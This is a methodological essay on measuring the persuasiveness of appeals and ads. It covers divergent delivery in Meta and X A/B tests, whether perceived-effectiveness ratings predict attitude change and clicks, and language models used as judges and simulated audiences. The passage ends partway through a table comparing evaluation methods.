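Suppose a simplified auction values an advertisement by multiplying its bid by the predicted probability of a click. The charity bids £1 per click, and the strongest rival advertisement is worth 3p per impression. The platform predicts a 5% chance that Amy will click on the story version and a 2% chance that she will click on the figures version. The story version is worth 5p and wins, while the figures version is worth 2p and loses. Amy had an equal chance of being in either group, but she will see the charity's advertisement only if she is in the story group. Ben, who likes spreadsheets,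 may see it only if he is in the figures group.

The platform then records whether the person clicked and uses this to improve its predictions. If text A's first few clicks happen to come from people who click on many things, the platform may show text A to more people like them, while text B's first clicks lead the platform to show it to different kinds of people.

Other advertisers also affect who sees a text. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advertisement about careers in science and technology without targeting either sex, and more men than women saw it. The same happened on three other platforms. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an advertiser with a fixed bid wins fewer auctions to reach them.

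### Equal texts with unequal results

Suppose texts A and B are equally persuasive. Frequent clickers click on either text 5% of the time, and everyone else clicks 1% of the time. The platform shows each text 10,000 times, but frequent clickers make up 80% of A's audience and 20% of B's. The click-through rates are

$$
\text{A: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 4.2\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.8\%.
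$$

Text A gets 420 clicks and text B gets 180. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and a bigger test would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference.

In general, if $w$ is the share of each group $g$ in a text's audience and $c$ is that group's click-through rate, the difference between the texts splits into two parts:

$$
\text{CTR}_A - \text{CTR}_B = \sum_g w_{A,g}\,(c_{A,g} - c_{B,g}) + \sum_g (w_{A,g} - w_{B,g})\,c_{B,g}
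$$

The first sum is the effect of the wording on A's audience, and the second is the effect of having a different audience. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 2.4 percentage points.

If the charity knew who the frequent clickers were, it could compare the texts separately among frequent and infrequent clickers and find no difference. But Meta's test results break audiences down only by characteristics such as age and sex, and the two audiences could match on both and still differ in how often they click.

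Divergent delivery can even make the weaker text win. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives an example with two kinds of people, poets and quants, and two advertisements, one based on words and one on numbers.

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra conversions per 100 poets | 12 | 8 |
| Extra conversions per 100 quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants in the audience | 42% | 74% |
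| Extra conversions per 100 people reached | 20 | 24 |
| The same, if both audiences were 57% quants | 23 | 20 |

The words advertisement works better than the numbers advertisement on both poets and quants. The numbers advertisement still scores higher in the test because the platform showed it to more quants, who respond more than poets to both advertisements.

### A fixed audience or an optimised one

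An A/B test on a platform could show which text persuades a fixed audience better, or which performs better once the platform has optimised delivery. In the example of the frequent clickers, the texts are equally persuasive to a fixed audience, but text A performs better after the platform optimises delivery.

A charity that will advertise only on this platform may need the second answer. If the software reliably finds frequent clickers for text A, the charity gains those 240 extra clicks, whatever caused them. Braun and Schwartz advise such advertisers to keep using the platforms' tests, provided the real campaign runs under the same conditions as the test. The advantage could disappear if it came from a few lucky early clicks or if the platform changes its software.

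A claim about a language model's persuasiveness requires comparing texts shown to similar audiences. If a model's appeals get more clicks than a fundraiser's because the platform shows them to frequent clickers, that advantage will disappear when both are sent to the same donors by letter or email. Companies make similar mistakes. One Fortune 500 company told Braun and Schwartz that it tests advertising ideas online and applies the results to other channels, including television, where the platform's software doesn't choose the audience.

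### Evidence of divergent delivery

Braun and Schwartz discovered the problem in their own experiment. In 2018 they helped the City of Detroit test 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, 12 for city jobs and two for unrelated local charities. Over three weeks, the advertisements were shown 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for a patrol officer.

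Those advertisements had different pictures as well as different texts. When only the wording varied, the audiences differed much less, with women making up 50.3% of the audience for emotional wording and 49.2% for rational wording. If women clicked 3% of the time and men 2%, this gap would change the click-through rate by about 0.01 percentage points, a negligible amount. The larger worry is that the audiences may also have differed in ways that Facebook didn't report.

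Burtch and colleagues could check this because they had access to the 72 numbers in Meta's user embedding and 14 simpler characteristics, such as age, sex and number of friends. They measured each difference between audiences in standard deviations and calculated the share above 0.2, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. That share was 22% in 181,890 A/B tests and only 0.16% in 3,204 holdout tests.

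A difference of 0.2 is much smaller than the difference in the 80/20 example, but it can still mislead. It corresponds to frequent clickers making up 55% of one audience and 45% of the other. With the same click rates as before, two equally persuasive texts would get click-through rates of 3.2% and 2.8%, so one would appear 14% better.

Many of the A/B tests deliberately used different audiences or budgets for the two versions, so the 22% overstates the problem for someone comparing texts. The table covers the 46,912 tests in which both versions had the same objective, target audience, budget and bid.

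| Objective | Tests | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 16,035 | 28.8% |

Burtch and colleagues explain that awareness campaigns show advertisements to as many people as possible, while conversion campaigns target people likely to buy. This doesn't explain why traffic campaigns, which aim to bring people to a website, had about twice as many large differences as conversion campaigns. Perhaps the software learns faster from clicks because they are more common. The traffic figure is probably the most relevant one in the table for anyone who compares texts by clicks.

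Some of these differences are due to chance. The smallest tests had only 30 sampled impressions per version, so few that a difference would exceed 0.2 about 44% of the time even if delivery were random. Significance tests account for sample size, and 25% of the full set of A/B tests were significant at the 5% level, five times as many as chance would produce. But the analysis counts repeated impressions from the same person as if they came from different people, which also produces too many significant results. Burtch and colleagues argue that the imbalance is too strong for this to matter much. They are probably right that divergent delivery is common, but its typical size remains uncertain.

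### Settings that reduce the differences

Burtch and colleagues also looked for awareness tests in which each version had a single still image and people saw it about once on average. Only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and no difference in them exceeded 0.2. In 17 more qualifying tests from the previous two years, 2.8% of differences exceeded 0.2. No difference exceeded 0.2 in a further test that one of the researchers had run, with five advertisements and over 1.8 million impressions. In all three sets, about 5% of the significance tests were significant, which is the share expected by chance.

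They therefore recommend giving every version the same budget, bid, schedule and target audience, choosing reach as the objective, and specifying where the advertisement will appear. The five-advertisement test also limited each person to one impression a week. The main drawback of this setup is that the platform no longer looks for people likely to click or donate, so the charity will probably pay more for each donation. The setup also measures the texts on a broader audience than the charity's real campaign would reach.

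Braun and Schwartz had called claims that such settings ensure balance "at best, conjecture". An earlier test with the reach objective had produced audiences that differed in age and sex. Burtch and colleagues reply that this test let Meta choose where each advertisement appeared, for instance on Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is plausible, and the newer evidence suggests that careful settings help a lot. But that evidence comes from 21 tests and from data that only Meta can check, and Burtch and colleagues don't claim that the settings remove the problem completely.

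They suggest that outsiders compare the audiences by sex and age, and distrust the test if any t-statistic (a difference divided by its standard error) exceeds 1.5. This rule is too strict to use alone, because with one comparison for sex and six for age groups, even a perfectly random test would fail it more than half the time. Passing it also doesn't guarantee that the audiences are similar in other ways.

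Many researchers who publish such tests seem unaware of the problem. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, found little recognition in published studies that their results mix the effects of advertisements and targeting. The problem had not become noticeably less common over time. Some researchers do report it. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) acknowledges that Meta apparently didn't distribute the study's advertisements at random, and that the treatment and control groups differed somewhat in age among people who answered the final questions.

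### The dispute over psychological targeting

In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements worked better when they matched people's personalities. They inferred people's extraversion and openness to new experiences from the pages they liked, then showed them matching or mismatching advertisements. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes that the experiments involved more than 3.5 million people. Matching advertisements received up to 40% more clicks and led to up to 50% more purchases.

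Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. Matz's team had run separate campaigns at the same time, so one person could see several versions, and Facebook chose viewers it expected to respond. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was extremely unlikely to explain their results, because they had found the same kind of interaction between personality and advertisement in several studies with different methods.

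Their reply is partly convincing. If one advertisement reached people who click more often, it would do better among both extraverts and introverts. That can't explain a pattern in which each advertisement does best with the group it was written for. To produce that pattern, Facebook would have to find people who click more often whenever the advertisement matched the audience.

But the software wouldn't need to find many more frequent clickers. Suppose they make up 60% of the people who see matching advertisements and 40% of those who see mismatching ones. With the click rates used above, the click-through rates would be 3.4% for matching advertisements and 2.6% for mismatching ones, a 31% increase even if matching had no effect on persuasion. Software designed to find people who respond to each advertisement could plausibly create such a difference in audiences. Matching may still have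 increased persuasion, but the experiments can't show by how much.

Matz and colleagues encouraged others to repeat their work with Facebook's new tools for "unbiased A/B testing". Braun and Schwartz used one of these tools in Detroit and still found divergent delivery, meaning that the platform showed different ads to different mixes of users.

Later experiments avoided the problem by showing advertisements outside the platform. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and other colleagues showed survey participants AI-written iPhone advertisements designed for different personalities. Participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone after seeing the advertisement for extraverts. For openness, the increase was $19, with a 95% interval that included zero. No delivery algorithm determined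 who saw these advertisements, so the study supports the idea that matching advertisements to personality can work. But it measured what participants said they would pay, not what they bought, so it doesn't confirm the size of the effects on Facebook.

### Designs that limit the problem

Rotating texts evenly gives each one about the same number of impressions. This prevents the platform from dropping a text after a few unlucky impressions, but it doesn't make the audiences alike. In the 80/20 example, both texts had 10,000 impressions. In Detroit, each job advertisement reached between 6,644 and 7,710 people, yet the share of women ranged from 46% to 53%. Rotation also reduces clicks, because the charity must keep showing a text that the platform predicts will do badly. It could even increase the distortion. Braun and Schwartz point out that when a test forces the platform to keep showing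 a weak text, it may search for the unusual people who respond to that text.

A holdout for each advertisement measures how many extra donations each text produced among the people the platform chose for it. This helps answer the question about optimised delivery, but not the one about a fixed audience, because the two holdout groups differ in the same way as the two audiences. The poets and quants example illustrates this, since the conversions in that table are already incremental. Separate holdouts also require about four times as many people as a direct comparison of the two texts, assuming equal-sized groups with similar variation, and the charity loses any donations that the advertisements would have produced in the holdout groups.

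Using many advertisements per condition helps when the differences in delivery are accidental. Sunkara and colleagues publish copies of advertisements on Meta with one minor change and compare their conversions with the originals'. Their new first stage reduced the differences beyond what chance would explain by a relative 8.6%, though they don't say how large these differences were. If accidental differences in delivery make each text's click-through rate vary by a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, they alone give a comparison of one story with one set of figures a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 25 texts of each kind, that standard error falls to 0.14 points.

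Averaging over many texts can't remove a difference in delivery that affects every text of one kind. In Detroit, the six emotional advertisements together still reached a slightly higher share of women than the six rational ones. If the platform tends to show stories to frequent clickers, 25 stories will have the same advantage as one. A language model can easily write the extra texts, but each needs enough impressions to measure its click-through rate. Running a few texts twice also helps, because the difference in results between identical copies shows how much delivery varies by chance.

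Another option is to advertise different texts in different places, as an experiment on X did by ZIP code. *Online Advertising as a Public Health and Recruitment Tool* (2008) suggested using location targeting to create comparison groups for internet campaigns. The charity could randomly assign towns to text A or text B, then compare donations from all residents, including those who never saw an advertisement. This measures the effect of running one campaign rather than the other in a town. The platform still chooses who sees the text within each town, so the result applies to optimised delivery unless the advertisement reaches nearly everyone. Comparing only click-through rates between towns would still distort the comparison, because the platform may show the two texts to different kinds of people.

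Randomising towns also requires many more people than randomising individuals, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If each town has 10,000 people and the correlation between residents' donations is only 0.001, the test needs about 11 times as many people.

The charity can learn which text persuades a fixed audience better by randomising outside the platform. For instance, it can send each text to a random half of its mailing list and compare donations per person, including people who never opened the email. This estimates the difference in persuasiveness for people on the list, who may respond differently from strangers on Facebook. It costs almost nothing if the list is long enough. Randomly varying the landing page, as Guerini and colleagues proposed, also gives a fair comparison, but only among people who clicked.

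Researchers can also control who sees each text by paying participants to rate them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) paid 2,851 people a total of about £3,000 to rate ten political advertisements each. However, these participants gave ratings instead of deciding whether to click.

A browser extension can combine random assignment with a real feed. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install an extension that hid nearly all advertisements or replaced targeted ones with untargeted ones. Removing the targeting sharply reduced clicks, which shows how much clicks depend on who sees an advertisement. A similar extension could insert text A or B at random. However, by the earlier calculation, detecting a difference between click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.1% would take about 242,000 impressions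 in total, or about 134 for each of 1,810 people. In practice it would take far more, because so many of the impressions would be repeats.

The platform could solve the problem by choosing people first and then randomly deciding which text each one sees. Braun and Schwartz call this proportional targeting and don't expect platforms to offer it soon. In their simulations, it usually produced fewer conversions during the test. An insider also recalled hearing that switching off divergent delivery would take one major platform two to three years of engineering.

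## Whether convincingness ratings predict attitude change and clicks

A charity with little money for testing could pay raters and publish the appeal they prefer, but this makes sense only if the appeals raters prefer also tend to change more minds or bring in more donations. Checking this requires a rating and a measured effect for each of many texts, and few researchers have collected both. Most of the evidence on attitudes comes from health campaigns, especially against smoking. The main evidence on clicks comes from an experiment with about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X.

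### Picking the better of two messages

Health researchers ask members of a message's audience to rate its likely impact, and call these ratings "perceived message effectiveness". Noar, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Measures in Tobacco Education Campaigns*, describe the ratings as a common way to develop and choose messages, but say researchers knew little about the measures.

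In a review from the same year, O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and a measure of actual persuasiveness, such as attitude, intention or behaviour. The higher-rated message was also more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which he reported as not significantly different from chance.

The ratings may be more accurate than the 58% agreement suggests. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval around 58% runs from about 50% to 66%, so the ratings may have been modestly useful. The experimental results are also sometimes wrong, because the less persuasive message can easily come out ahead in a small experiment. Suppose the experiments are right about which message is more persuasive 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Ratings that were right 66% of the time would then agree with the experiments in $0.66 \times 0.75 + 0.34 \times 0.25 = 58\%$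 of pairs.

Even 66% accuracy wouldn't help the charity much. Suppose the better of two appeals brings in 100 donations and the other brings in 80. Choosing by coin toss would bring in 90 on average, compared with 91.6 using ratings that are right 58% of the time and 93.2 if they are right 66% of the time. That gain may be worth a few pounds spent on raters, but it doesn't justify skipping an experiment that the charity can afford.

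Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work in politics to predict the results of experiments on campaign messages. Their predictions were barely better than chance and not meaningfully better than those of members of the public, so carelessness or inexperience among paid raters probably isn't the whole explanation for O'Keefe's result.

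### Comparing people or comparing messages

Many positive correlations support the use of ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes, after correcting for unreliable measurement. Across six studies that followed people after they saw anti-smoking messages, ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting.

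O'Keefe objects that these correlations compare people, but choosing a message requires comparing messages. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this invented example with four readers of the wells charity's appeals.

| Reader | Appeal | Rating, 0 to 100 | Support afterwards, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular donor | Story | 80 | 85 |
| Sceptic | Story | 40 | 45 |
| Regular donor | Figures | 90 | 80 |
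| Sceptic | Figures | 50 | 40 |

Across the four readers, ratings and support have a correlation of 0.93. But the figures version has the higher average rating (70 against 60) and the story version produces more support (65 against 60), so a charity that chose by ratings would publish the appeal that produces less support.

The correlation in the table comes entirely from the difference between donors and sceptics, and O'Keefe suspects that something similar happens in real data. Smokers who already plan to quit tend to rate anti-smoking advertisements highly, and they are more likely to quit later whether or not the advertisements influence them. If so, ratings might be more useful for finding receptive people than for finding persuasive messages.

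The correlation across messages is the one that matters to the charity. O'Keefe ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by their ratings and by their actual persuasiveness, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.05. This average is also imprecise. If every study had compared three messages, chance alone would often move it by up to 0.23 in either direction, so a weak positive relationship remains possible.

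A successful campaign shows that the chosen advertisements worked, but not that ratings helped to choose them. Showing that would also require running advertisements that the raters had rejected. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, nevertheless argue that the success of public health media campaigns reinforces the value of ratings in planning them.

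Another defence of the ratings is that a good opinion of a message leads to persuasion. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard and colleagues compared statistical models of how people respond to messages that try to frighten them. In two datasets of about 200 people each, the model in which a good opinion of the message leads to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. The researchers collected each dataset at a single time, so they inferred the order of events from the model. Even if the inference is right, it describes what happens within a person and doesn't show which of two messages would persuade more people.

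*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a randomised trial. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself measures persuasiveness with ratings, cites the trial against the critics. According to that paper's summary of the trial, vaping-prevention advertisements that participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Random assignment makes this better evidence because it allows a comparison between advertisements rather than between people. The strength of the evidence depends on how many advertisements the researchers can compare separately. A trial that compares two sets of advertisements adds one pair to O'Keefe's 151, however many people take part.

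Ratings may therefore help predict which message will change more attitudes, but the evidence from comparing messages is weak, and most of it predates modern language models. If a model's drafts are all fluent and similar in quality, ratings could be even less useful for choosing among them.

### Ju and Aral's experiment on X

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) compared ratings with clicks on a much larger scale. They recruited 2,234 Americans through Prolific and randomly paired each with another participant or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. For each advertisement, they wrote a headline and two other pieces of text, and chose or generated an image. The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements.

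Another 1,168 people then each rated 40 advertisements, shown as they would appear on a social network. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much they agreed that the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", that the image was visually appealing, and that they were likely to click. Each advertisement received about four sets of ratings.

None of these statements is about whether the advertisement is convincing, and the first one combines four qualities. The word "present" matters because many participants submitted advertisements with parts of the text missing. Participants working with the AI filled in the headline about 15 percentage points more often than those working with another person, and the main text about 17 points more often. Some text ratings were probably low because there was little or no text to rate. A charity that compares finished drafts therefore can't count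 on the same relationship between ratings and clicks.

For the field test, Ju and Aral chose 2,000 advertisements, balanced between the two kinds of pair and across ten levels of rated click likelihood. They ran them on X in 400 campaigns of five advertisements, each in its own randomly chosen set of 24 or 25 ZIP codes. Over 20 days in early 2025, X displayed the advertisements 4.9 million times and people clicked on them 7,546 times. X's software still chose who saw each advertisement, so divergent delivery may have affected the results, and Ju and Aral interpret the results with this in mind. Every advertisement linked to its own copy of the report, so the researchers could record how long visitors spent reading.

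The table shows how each outcome changed when an advertisement's rating was one point higher. Click-through rates cover the 1,962 advertisements left after exclusions, costs per click cover the 1,822 with at least one click, and viewing times cover the 1,675 whose copy of the report had at least one recorded visit. The 95% intervals, in brackets, were calculated from the published standard errors.

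| Outcome | One point more for text | One point more for image |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | +3.5% (0.7% to 6.3%) | +0.8% (−1.5% to 3.2%) |
| Cost per click | −$0.07 (−$0.26 to $0.12) | −$0.18 (−$0.39 to $0.03) |
| Viewing time | +5.5% (1.5% to 9.8%) | −0.1% (−4.1% to 4.1%) |

The percentages in the first row are relative changes. The average click-through rate was 0.14%, so a text rating one point higher goes with about five extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. An advertiser with a large budget would value those clicks, but two texts with equal ratings can easily differ by much more. The evidence for the link is only moderately strong, because its p-value of about 0.015 would not be significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons in the table.

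The result for viewing time depends on the averaging method. Ju and Aral first averaged viewing time across the visits to each advertisement's copy of the report, so an advertisement with one visitor counted as much as one with ten. When they weighted every visit equally, the increase fell to about 2.4% and was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence that higher image quality improved cost per click is weak, although the paper's abstract reports this as a finding. The estimated improvement of 18 cents is small compared with the average cost of $7.53, and its confidence interval includes zero. When the model also accounted for who made the advertisement, the estimate was almost the same but no longer significant even at the 10% level.

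### The rating that asked about clicking

In the paper's appendix, Ju and Aral added rated click likelihood to the models that already included text and image ratings, and found no detectable relationship with click-through rate. Each additional point of rated click likelihood went with a click-through rate about 1.8% lower, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The rating didn't predict cost per click or viewing time either.

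The analysis compares advertisements with the same text and image ratings, so this doesn't establish that people can't predict clicks. Rated click likelihood correlated at 0.55 with text ratings and 0.68 with image ratings, and the two together account for about 58% of its variation. The coefficient therefore shows only whether the other 42% helps predict clicks, and much of that may be noise from having just four raters.

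Ju and Aral don't report how well rated click likelihood predicts clicks by itself, but their published coefficients and correlations allow a rough estimate. If the three ratings vary by similar amounts, each extra point of rated click likelihood would go with a click-through rate about 1.6% higher, without controlling for the other two ratings. That is less than half the figure for the text rating, and probably too small to distinguish from zero in these data. A charity that wants clicks would apparently do no better by asking raters whether they would click than by asking whether the text is clear and engaging.

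Ratings of click likelihood were more accurate for comparing the two kinds of pair. Advertisements made with the AI scored 0.32 points higher on text and 0.14 points lower on images, but almost the same on click likelihood. On X, Ju and Aral found that these advertisements had a click-through rate 1% lower than the others, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 4% higher. The ratings and the click data agree in showing no clear difference, but with only two groups to compare, the agreement may be a coincidence.

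Ju and Aral nevertheless conclude that working with AI improved the text enough to increase clicks by about 1%. They get this figure by multiplying the 0.32-point gain in text ratings by the slope that links text ratings to clicks. The gain comes from a randomised comparison, but the slope doesn't, since nobody assigned good or bad text to advertisements at random. People who wrote clear text may also have taken more care over everything else. The total difference in clicks is more trustworthy, and a company relying on the text ratings would have expected an improvement that didn't appear.

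### How noise hides agreement

Random error in ratings and click-through rates weakens the observed correlation between them. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For an advertisement with a true click-through rate of 1% and 2,450 impressions, the standard error of the observed rate is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 / 2450}$, or 0.2 percentage points. If the true rates of different advertisements also have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, chance accounts for half the observed variance and the reliability is 0.5. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.27$.

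The advertisements on X had about the same number of impressions but a much lower click-through rate. They averaged about four clicks each, so chance alone made the observed rates vary by about half their average. How much this noise hides any relationship between ratings and clicks depends on how much the true rates varied, again assuming a reliability of 0.6 for the ratings.

| Variation in true CTR, relative to its average | Reliability of CTR | A true correlation of 0.5 appears as |
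|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The number of advertisements without any clicks helps show which row is right. If all 1,962 had the same expected number of clicks, about 40 would have received none by chance, but 140 did. A standard statistical model of click counts can produce that many if the expected number of clicks varies by about 50% between advertisements. Some of this variation must come from differences in impressions and audience, so the last row is probably close to an upper limit.

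Ju and Aral report slopes rather than correlations, and noise affects the two differently. Random error in the ratings shrinks a slope, on average, to roughly its true value times the ratings' reliability, while random error in the click-through rates only makes it less precise. In their data, each extra point in the text rating went with 3.5% more clicks. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.6, the increase would be about 6% without the rating error. The paper doesn't give the ratings' reliability, which could well be below 0.6 with four raters per advertisement.

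We can estimate from these numbers how strongly text ratings would correlate with clicks if neither contained noise. The paper's standard errors imply that average text ratings varied between advertisements by about 1.2 points. If true click-through rates varied by 20% to 50%, the noise-free correlation would be between 0.1 and 0.3. At the upper end of the slope's confidence interval, it could approach 0.5. All these values are below 0.7, the benchmark Dementaviciute and colleagues use for two measures of the same thing. Noise can explain why the relationship is hard to detect, but it probably doesn't hide a strong one. This conclusion would change if true click-through rates varied by only 10%, because the same slope would then imply a correlation above 0.5.

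Researchers can replace these assumptions with two split-half checks. One would randomly divide each advertisement's impressions in half, and the other would do the same with its raters. Ju and Aral already have all the data needed for both checks.

Spreading the impressions over almost 2,000 advertisements made it about twice as easy to distinguish a relationship from zero as concentrating them on 75 would have. With 75 advertisements, the same 7,546 clicks could have given each one about 100, making the click-through rates less noisy, with a reliability of 0.8 if true rates vary by 20%. But a correlation across 75 advertisements has a 95% margin of about ±0.23. The charity, by contrast, wants to know which of a few texts is best, so it needs many clicks for each.

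### Stopping at purchase intention

Many studies comparing human and AI advertising never run the advertisements. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare advertisements written by language models with ones by human experts. The first study had 400 participants and used advertisements written for people who are open to new experiences or prone to worry. Participants rated how much they liked an advertisement, how likely they were to buy the product and how interested they were in learning more. They then chose between an AI-written and a human-written advertisement shown side by side, and picked the AI's 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

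The second study, with 800 participants, used advertisements based on four general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority and to the product's popularity. This time participants preferred the AI's advertisements in 59.1% of choices, and in 63.0% of those that involved authority. Participants who recognised an advertisement as AI-made chose it 21.2 percentage points less often. Meguellati and colleagues describe the overall result as "persuasion superiority".

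By the definitions used here, the 59.1% is a convincingness rating at best, because it records which advertisement people preferred, not whether either one changed what they wanted or did. Meguellati and colleagues deliberately avoided a live test because other influences would have complicated the comparison. That is a reasonable concern, since in their study the researchers chose what participants saw, and no delivery software could give one advertisement a better audience. But participants also couldn't ignore an advertisement, click on it or buy anything, and an advantage in ratings can disappear when people have those choices. In Ju and Aral's study, raters saw a clear advantage for the AI's text, but the finished advertisements attracted no more clicks.

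Purchase intention may be closer to buying than a preference is, depending on how researchers collect it. If they randomly assign each participant to see one advertisement or none, and then ask how likely the participant is to buy the product, the experiment is of the same kind as those on attitude change. If participants instead say whether they would buy after each of a series of advertisements, they can easily start judging the advertisements. Rated click likelihood has this problem, because a rater who had just seen 39 other advertisements for the same report was unlikely to be deciding whether to read it.

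People may also overestimate how much they will buy. If both groups do so by the same amount, the better advertisement still scores higher. The comparison fails when one advertisement produces more intentions that people don't act on. A touching story about a charity might do this if readers want to think of themselves as generous but have forgotten the charity by payday.

### Poor measures or different things

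Ratings might differ from other measures because they capture persuasiveness poorly, since raters may reward polish or be unable to predict what will influence other people. Or ratings and clicks might both be good measures of different things. For example, a clear summary of a report can deserve a high rating and still give readers no reason to open the report.

Some evidence favours the first explanation, at least for attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The direction and size of the difference between versions were "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If these outcomes usually agree with each other, but ratings predict the more effective version in only 58% of pairs, the ratings are the more likely source of the disagreement.

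The similarity concerns kinds of messages averaged over many studies, so two particular appeals from one charity may not follow it. It also didn't hold in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The link to clicks is even less certain, because people can click out of curiosity or by accident.

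The weak relationship between ratings and clicks could come from poor ratings, from a real difference between liking a text and clicking on it, or from both. Ju and Aral's results don't fit either explanation neatly. Text ratings predicted both clicks and viewing time, which suggests that they measure something useful, although the evidence for each is modest. Rated click likelihood added nothing detectable to the other two ratings, which suggests that it doesn't measure the same thing as actual clicks, but the data may have been too noisy to tell.

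To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to measure attitude change for the same texts. The explanations predict different patterns in the correlations across texts, after correcting for noise.

| | Ratings and attitude change | Attitude change and clicks | Ratings and clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings are poor measures | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Clicks measure something different | Strong | Weak | Weak |

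O'Keefe's review suggests that convincingness ratings correlate only weakly with attitude change, and the experiment on X suggests that they correlate only weakly with clicks too. Neither provides evidence on the correlation between attitude change and clicks. If that is also weak, both explanations are right, and the charity can't use either ratings or clicks as a substitute for measuring attitudes.

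Such a study is expensive but feasible. Suppose a language model writes 200 appeals whose true effects on attitudes have a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale, while people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Measuring each appeal's effect with a reliability of 0.8 requires a standard error of 1.5 points, or about 280 readers per appeal. Also asking readers for their opinions before they read the appeal reduces this to about 100, if their answers before and after correlate at 0.8. The experiment would then need 20,000 readers and a control group, about as many participants as in some of the political persuasion experiments. With 200 appeals, the observed correlations would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, and the corrected ones would have a wider margin. That is enough precision to tell a strong relationship from a weak one.

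Two cheaper tests would help explain a weak correlation between ratings and clicks. The first is to add raters. If four raters give a reliability of 0.6, sixteen would give about 0.86, and the observed correlation of 0.27 in the first example should rise to about 0.33. If it stays the same in a sample of thousands of advertisements, the raters probably share a preference unrelated to clicking, such as one for longer or more polished text. The second test is to randomly assign each rater one question (which text is clearer, which would make them click, or which would make them donate) and see which question's answers best predict each outcome. If answers about donating predicted donations but not clicks, and answers about clicking predicted clicks but not donations, that would be good evidence that clicks and donations depend on different qualities of a text and that raters can tell those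 qualities apart.

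## Language models as judges and simulated audiences

Measuring how 200 appeals change attitudes would take about 20,000 readers, but a language model can process them in minutes for very little money. Researchers and companies therefore increasingly use models in place of people, in four main ways.

| Substitute | Input | Output | Human measure it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | One or two texts, or a conversation, with instructions | A score or a choice | Convincingness rating |
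| Scorer trained on human ratings | One text or a pair | A score | Convincingness rating |
| Simulated persuadee | A role to play, and a message or conversation | An opinion, an answer or an action | Attitude change, or action inside a study |
| Click predictor | A text, often with its audience and date | A predicted click-through rate, or the likely winner of a pair | Clicks |

A model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions, so a researcher can use one without collecting any ratings. A trained scorer, such as the one Pauli and colleagues trained on Persuasive-Pairs, needs thousands of ratings to learn from. Judges and scorers can both favour whichever text comes first, so careful researchers present each pair of texts in both orders.

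A researcher can restart a simulated donor and show it a different text, which isn't possible with a real donor. This allows an exact comparison of the two texts, but only of their effect on the simulated donor. The result also depends heavily on the role the model is given. Dementaviciute and colleagues had one model try to talk another into accepting a harmless request, and found that the second model accepted almost every request unless its instructions told it to resist.

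### Nine methods on fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. They used GPT-4.1 mini for every simulated persuadee and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a method needed one, so differences between the rankings could not come from using different judges or persuadees. None of the methods predicts clicks. The last column of the table shows how closely each method's ranking follows general capability, which the researchers measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following.

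| Method | The evaluated model's task | Source of the score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Persuadee's stated opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
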